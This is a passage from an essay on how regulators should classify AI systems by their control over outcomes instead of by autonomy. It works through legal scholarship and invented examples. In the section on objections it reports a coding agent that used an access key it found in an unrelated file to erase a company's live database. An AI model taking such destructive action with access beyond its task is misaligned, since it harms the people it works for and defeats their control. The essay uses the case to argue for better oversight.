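2. How much harm a system can do depends on what it can change, and on whether anyone can stop or reverse a mistake in time.
3. A system's autonomy and self-modification don't determine either of these.
4. A regulator can judge control over outcomes well enough to sort systems before they do damage.
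5. A regulator who can judge what matters directly shouldn't sort by a looser proxy.
6. Control over outcomes should therefore decide the class.

Some evidence supports premise 3. Robodebt did enormous damage with a fixed formula, and Anthropic found that autonomy varied widely among low-risk actions. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) provides the legal case for premises 1 and 5. It derives six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law. A definition should not be over-inclusive, covering cases that don't need regulating, which in the EU can breach the principle of proportionality. It should not be under-inclusive, missing cases that do need regulating. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Schuett argues that the term "AI" fails the most important of these requirements, and that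 lawmakers should start from the risks they want to reduce. For example, a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays may use the same technology as one that can buy things, but only the second raises questions of consumer protection.

Schuett doesn't go as far as premise 6, however. He recommends considering a system's application, its capabilities and the technique behind it together, because none of these matches the risk well enough alone. In a later version of the paper, he suggests that the EU should treat a recruiting tool based on simple statistics differently from one based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples), since the risks differ. The risks may differ, but a bad formula can reject as many applicants as a bad neural network.

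### Two readings of "control"

"Control over outcomes" could mean how much the system decides, or how well people can foresee, stop or undo what it does. These two readings sometimes lead to different classifications.

Suppose a city uses a program to assign 3,000 children to schools. The program applies a published formula, and no official alters the results. If the class depends on how much the system decides, the program belongs near the top, because it decides every placement. But parents can check the formula themselves, and the results come out in March, so an appeals panel can move a child before school starts in September. The program therefore belongs much lower if the class depends on whether people can intervene.

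A child protection office has the opposite problem. Its software only suggests the order in which social workers should read 80 new reports. The social workers decide what to do about each one, so the software determines very little. But a report in 79th place may wait two weeks, and nobody will know it should have been first until a child has been hurt. If we judge the two systems by people's chances to intervene, this sorting tool is the more dangerous one.

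A good rule needs to account for both how much the system decides, which indicates how much is at stake, and people's ability to intervene, which indicates the margin for error.

The ability to intervene has two parts, foreseeability and control, which *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) treats as separate legal problems. C-Path, a program that analyses breast cancer samples, found that the tissue around a tumour was a better guide to a patient's prognosis than the cancer cells, contrary to what most doctors thought. Its designers couldn't have predicted that result, but they never lost control of the program. With a landmine, people can foresee what it will do but can't control it once it has been laid.

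Scherer also distinguishes a loss of local control, where the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, where no human can. If a thief steals the password to a shop's AI agent, the shop has lost local control, but the thief could still switch the agent off. A loss of general control is usually much worse, and Scherer warns that control may be hard to regain over a system that learns and adapts. That difficulty is one of the better reasons for a regulator to care about self-modification.

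### Who answers for an autonomous system

Foreseeability also matters when a victim sues. Scherer worries that courts could treat what a system learned after its sale as the real cause of the harm. The designers might then escape liability because nobody could have foreseen the system's particular act, and the victim might get no compensation.

British regulators have tried to deny a similar excuse to companies that deploy agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its joint statement of October 30, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) summarizes the message as being that the law still applies, notably to firms that offer agents to consumers. Earlier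 that month, the data protection regulator had addressed autonomy more explicitly, warning companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). A deployer therefore can't reduce its responsibility by giving an agent more freedom.

That principle determines who answers for an agent, but that person may not be able to intervene. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes how a company can name an employee as an agent's owner even though that person didn't design it, can't fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. The employee then takes the blame for a system that someone else controls. A Harvard group has instead proposed placing liability on whoever actually controls the agent, an approach modelled on how medieval English law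 classified dogs, foxes and wolves.

### Four questions

The two readings can be turned into a test that an inspector could apply to a particular deployment.

1. What can the system change? The answer should cover everything it can reach, including accounts and passwords that nobody meant it to use.
2. How large is the effect? This depends on how badly a mistake could hurt one person, and how many people it could hurt before anyone noticed.
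3. Can someone undo it in time? A reversal counts only if it comes before the lasting harm.
4. Who can intervene? That person needs enough information to spot a mistake, the authority to act and the time to do so.

The answers shouldn't be averaged, because a good answer to one question can't make up for a terrible answer to another. A system goes in the lowest class if it can't change anything that other people rely on, or if its worst plausible mistake would be trivial in total. It goes in the middle class if a mistake would matter but a particular person could reliably undo it in time. Otherwise it goes in the highest class.

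Consider three invented systems:

- A chess program runs for a month without supervision on a computer that has no network connection. It looks for new openings, rewrites its own code every hour, and saves its results to a file.
- A shop's AI agent answers 300 refund requests a day. It can pay up to €40 per request and €2,000 a day in total. A manager reads the log every morning, and customers can appeal to that manager.
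- An electricity company's script lists the homes whose bills are 90 days overdue. At 6 p.m. on Friday, a clerk approves the list of about 600 homes, and the script cuts off their power remotely. About 2 percent of them have in fact paid, but the payment hasn't reached the right account yet.

| | Chess program | Refund agent | Disconnection script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Very high | High | Low: a person approves each list |
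| Self-modification | Constant | None | None |
| What it can change | One file | The shop's money | Power to people's homes |
| Size of the effect | None | At most €2,000 a day, plus some wrongly refused customers | About 12 homes wrongly cut off each week |
| Undone in time? | Nothing to undo | Usually, the next morning | No: the office reopens on Monday at 8 a.m. |
| Who can intervene | Nobody needs to | The manager | Nobody until Monday |
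| Class | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

The chess program is the most autonomous of the three and the only one that modifies itself, but it is harmless. It would also fit the definition of recursive self-improvement that Schuett suggests for future rules on very advanced AI: "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance".

The script is the least autonomous, but it could leave a family without heating for 62 hours in January. The clerk is a human in the loop but sees only account numbers and amounts owed, so approving the list doesn't prevent the mistakes. The company could lower the script's class by running it on Monday mornings and staffing a phone line that can restore power within an hour. This is worth encouraging because it would make the cut-offs less dangerous, whereas a second approval button probably wouldn't.

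The test still relies on judgment, and inspectors could disagree about which mistakes are plausible or how quickly a cold house becomes dangerous. In Aiken's survey, people labelled impact more consistently than autonomy, but they were far from unanimous about either.

### "Outcomes become clear too late"

If a regulator has to wait for the outcome before classifying a system, the classification comes too late to prevent the worst harms, such as deaths. Scherer makes a related point about liability law, which mostly acts after the damage and may therefore be ineffective against a catastrophic risk.

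The reply is that the four questions are about possible outcomes, which an inspector can examine in advance. For example, the electricity company can learn that its office is closed at weekends before any home is wrongly cut off. Scherer's own proposal also relies on checks before release. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe after developers had tested them in closed environments, such as computers with no network connection.

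This reply works if people know what a system can reach, but they sometimes don't. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was working in a staging environment (a copy used for testing) when it ran into a problem with its login details. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what happened next. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across an access key for PocketOS's cloud hosting, and with that key it erased the volume containing the live database. If PocketOS had answered the first question by describing the agent's assignment, it would have said that the agent could change only the test copy. A search for stored keys would have given a more accurate answer.

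Regulators can also limit the damage from what they fail to foresee. According to the law firm Wiggin, the DRCF has suggested that developers release agents' capabilities in steps so that people can monitor them in real time. As with the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot, a stepwise release is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. The reply to this objection mostly succeeds, but when nobody can work out what a system might do, it is safer to assume the worst and restrict its access.

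### "General-purpose models have no fixed outcome"

The same language model can summarise news articles and help doctors choose treatments. Engin and Hand (2025) use this example in *Toward Adaptive Categories* to show that risk comes from the context of use and isn't built into the model. So it is hard to see what outcome a regulator could use to classify the model itself.

Supporters of the outcomes view can reply that regulators should classify deployments. A hospital that gives the model access to prescriptions and a newspaper that uses it for summaries have created different systems, and each organization can answer the four questions about its own. If an office assistant has access to everything on the company's network, its class should depend on the worst thing it could plausibly do there. This gives the company a reason to restrict the assistant's access.

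The reply fails for the developer, though, because some duties have to apply before any deployment exists. A developer needs to know whether a model can help make a weapon before thousands of customers get it, and no single customer could find this out or fix it. Schuett similarly suggests that regulators focus on capabilities for artificial general intelligence, because it makes little sense to list its applications. The law firm Ashurst describes a related problem in an earlier DRCF paper, the "many hands" problem of responsibility being split between the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. An outcomes test can classify what the deployer does, but the model's provider needs a separate test based on capability.

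A deployment's effects can also change while the technology stays the same. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that gradually becomes an elderly person's main companion. Ning and Ding object that risk tiers are based on what a system does and not on what kind of entity it is, so a robot that comforts a grieving child can share a tier with software that recommends videos. They would classify systems by how deeply each one is involved in computing, the physical world, social life and thinking, with the most weight on social life.

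But the cleaning robot supports the outcomes view at least as well as Ning and Ding's. The robot hasn't changed, but switching it off now would hurt someone, and the second and third questions can cover that. Ning and Ding are more convincing when they argue that regulators should reassess a system after major updates, after a period such as 12 months, or when users report that their relationship with it has changed. An outcomes test needs a similar schedule, because a class assigned on the day of sale can be wrong a year later.

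### "Deployers will understate the impact"

The company that wants to use a system usually knows most about it and gains most from a low class. Canada's questionnaire already has this weakness, since departments score their own systems. British regulators have also had trouble getting information from companies. DRCF (2026), a November 16 letter to ministers about personal AI agents, sets out what four of them expect of firms that bring agents to market. Loosemore quotes the regulators' complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

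A regulator can make understatement harder by asking for facts instead of ratings. A company can easily call an impact "moderate", but it would have to lie to claim that its script disconnects 60 homes a week when its logs record 600. The regulator can ask which accounts a system can use, what its spending limits are, how many people it affects and how long it took to reverse the last ten mistakes.

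Inspectors still have to check the answers. Suppose a company saves €200,000 by understating its system's impact. If inspectors audit one company in 20 and always detect the lie, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only if the fine is more than €4 million, because 5 percent of €4 million is €200,000. If they audited one company in four, a fine of just over €800,000 would be enough.

Liability could partly replace audits. Under Scherer's proposal, someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while companies behind an uncertified system would have to pay even if they had been careful. The agency could certify a system for certain settings only. If the class worked the same way, a company that declared a low-impact use would be liable without proof of negligence when its system did something more serious. This would discourage false declarations, but only by companies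 that expected to be caught and could afford to pay.

The reply succeeds only if the regulator has the staff to audit or the courts impose this kind of liability. Otherwise the objection stands, but it applies equally to declared levels of autonomy, as Tesla's two descriptions of Full Self-Driving showed, so it isn't a reason to prefer them.

### "Training compute is cheaper to check"

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A widely used rule of thumb estimates it as

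*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 300 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is over the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for models with systemic risk and well under the 10<sup>26</sup> in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

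Compute has advantages as a proxy. The developer can calculate it before training starts, an auditor can check the figure against chip records and electricity bills, and nobody has to predict what customers will do. Schuett rates criteria based on technique as precise, understandable and practicable, and says the necessary information is easy to obtain. Schuett's examples are training methods, but the same is true of compute. The idea of using computing power as a cutoff dates back to at least 2016, when Scherer suggested that an agency might exclude computers above a certain power from early safety tests.

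Schuett also finds that criteria based on technique match risk poorly, and so does training compute. The disconnection script needed none. The hospital and the newspaper might use the same model, with the same training compute, for very different purposes. A developer can also stay under a threshold by making a slightly smaller model. With 150 billion weights and the same data, the model in the example above would need 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and fall below the EU's threshold, though the two models might be about equally dangerous.

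A fixed number also goes out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, then after two years a developer could match the larger model with a ninth of the compute, or 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The figure also excludes improvements made after training, such as those the Darwin Gödel Machine made to its own code.

This objection succeeds only for deciding which developers must test their models before release. Compute is a sensible criterion there because a regulator needs an easy way to choose while the outcomes are still unknown. It is a poor criterion for deciding how closely to supervise a refund agent or a disconnection script. A regulator could consistently use compute for developers and the four questions for deployers.

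### "Autonomy itself removes chances to intervene"

The last objection is aimed at premise 3. Each time a company removes an approval step, it also removes a chance to catch a mistake, so autonomy affects outcomes directly. A simple formula shows how:

expected damage = *p* × *n* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that an action goes wrong, *n* is the number of actions before someone steps in, and *d* is the average damage from each mistake. Autonomy mostly affects *n*. Suppose the refund agent gets 2 percent of its requests wrong, and these mistakes cost an average of €15 each. The expected damage is then €90 with a daily review (0.02 × 300 × €15) and €630 with a weekly one.

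The formula also shows why autonomy can't set the class by itself. For the chess program, *d* is zero, so the damage is zero however long it runs. For the disconnection script, *p* × *n* is only 12, but each mistake leaves a home without power for a weekend. Averages can hide the worst case, too. If a single fault made the agent approve every request, the agent could pay out €12,000 in a day, so the €2,000 limit matters more than the €90 estimate.

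Supporters of the outcomes view can reply that the fourth question, whether anyone can intervene, already covers this. They are right, but they concede much of the objection, because a regulator can't answer that question without finding out how long the system runs alone, how fast it acts and whether its reviewers are paying attention.

Those facts also change over time. Engin and Hand separate three properties that a single label tends to merge: decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without people) and accountability (who answers for the result). A fraud detection algorithm that only flags suspicious payments for someone to review can have high process autonomy but little decision authority. If the bank later lets it refuse payments, its authority rises and it needs stronger safeguards, even though the software hasn't changed.

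An AI system's authority can also grow without the bank, hospital or office deciding to increase it. In one of Engin and Hand's examples, a medical tool starts as an adviser, but doctors come to trust it so much that they rarely overrule it. Engin and Hand suggest that hospitals measure how often doctors overrule the tool, although a low rate doesn't by itself show that the doctors have stopped checking. Engin and Hand also describe a threshold beyond which people can't check every output and have to rely on samples.

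The objection therefore refutes the strict outcomes view, in which autonomy is irrelevant. It doesn't show that autonomy should determine the class, because the amount of damage still depends on what the system can change.

### Outcomes for the class, autonomy for the duties

A mixed position keeps most of the argument and accepts this last objection. Control over outcomes sets a system's class, and autonomy and self-modification set the duties within that class. For the three invented systems, it might work like this:

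| System | Class | Duties because of autonomy | Duties because of self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Lowest | None | None |
| Refund agent | Middle | A daily spending limit and a daily review | None now; a fixed set of test requests if it starts to edit its own instructions |
| Disconnection script | Highest | A reviewer who can see recent payments and has time to check them | None while the rule stays the same |

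Engin and Hand hold a version of this position. They suggest starting from the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act and tracking authority, autonomy and accountability within each tier, so that oversight can become stricter as a system takes on more. The Act's rule on human oversight already works partly this way. Engin and Hand warn that categories which change too often would confuse companies, and they admit that nobody yet has a standard way to measure the three properties.

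Canada's directive and ExxonMobil's framework also assess impact first, but they use the result to limit how much a system may do alone. The joint guidance on AI agents from American and allied cyber agencies applies similar reasoning to single actions. It recommends mandatory human approval for high-risk actions, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. Under that advice, the refund agent could keep paying €40 refunds by itself but would need human approval before closing a customer's account.

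Some companies have also asked for a mixture. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that firms told the DRCF they wanted outcome-based rules tied to different levels of autonomy. That could mean that outcomes set the class and autonomy sets the duties, or that each level of autonomy has its own required outcomes. Under the second arrangement, the chess program would return to the top of the scale, and its owner would have to show that running it unsupervised for a month does no harm.
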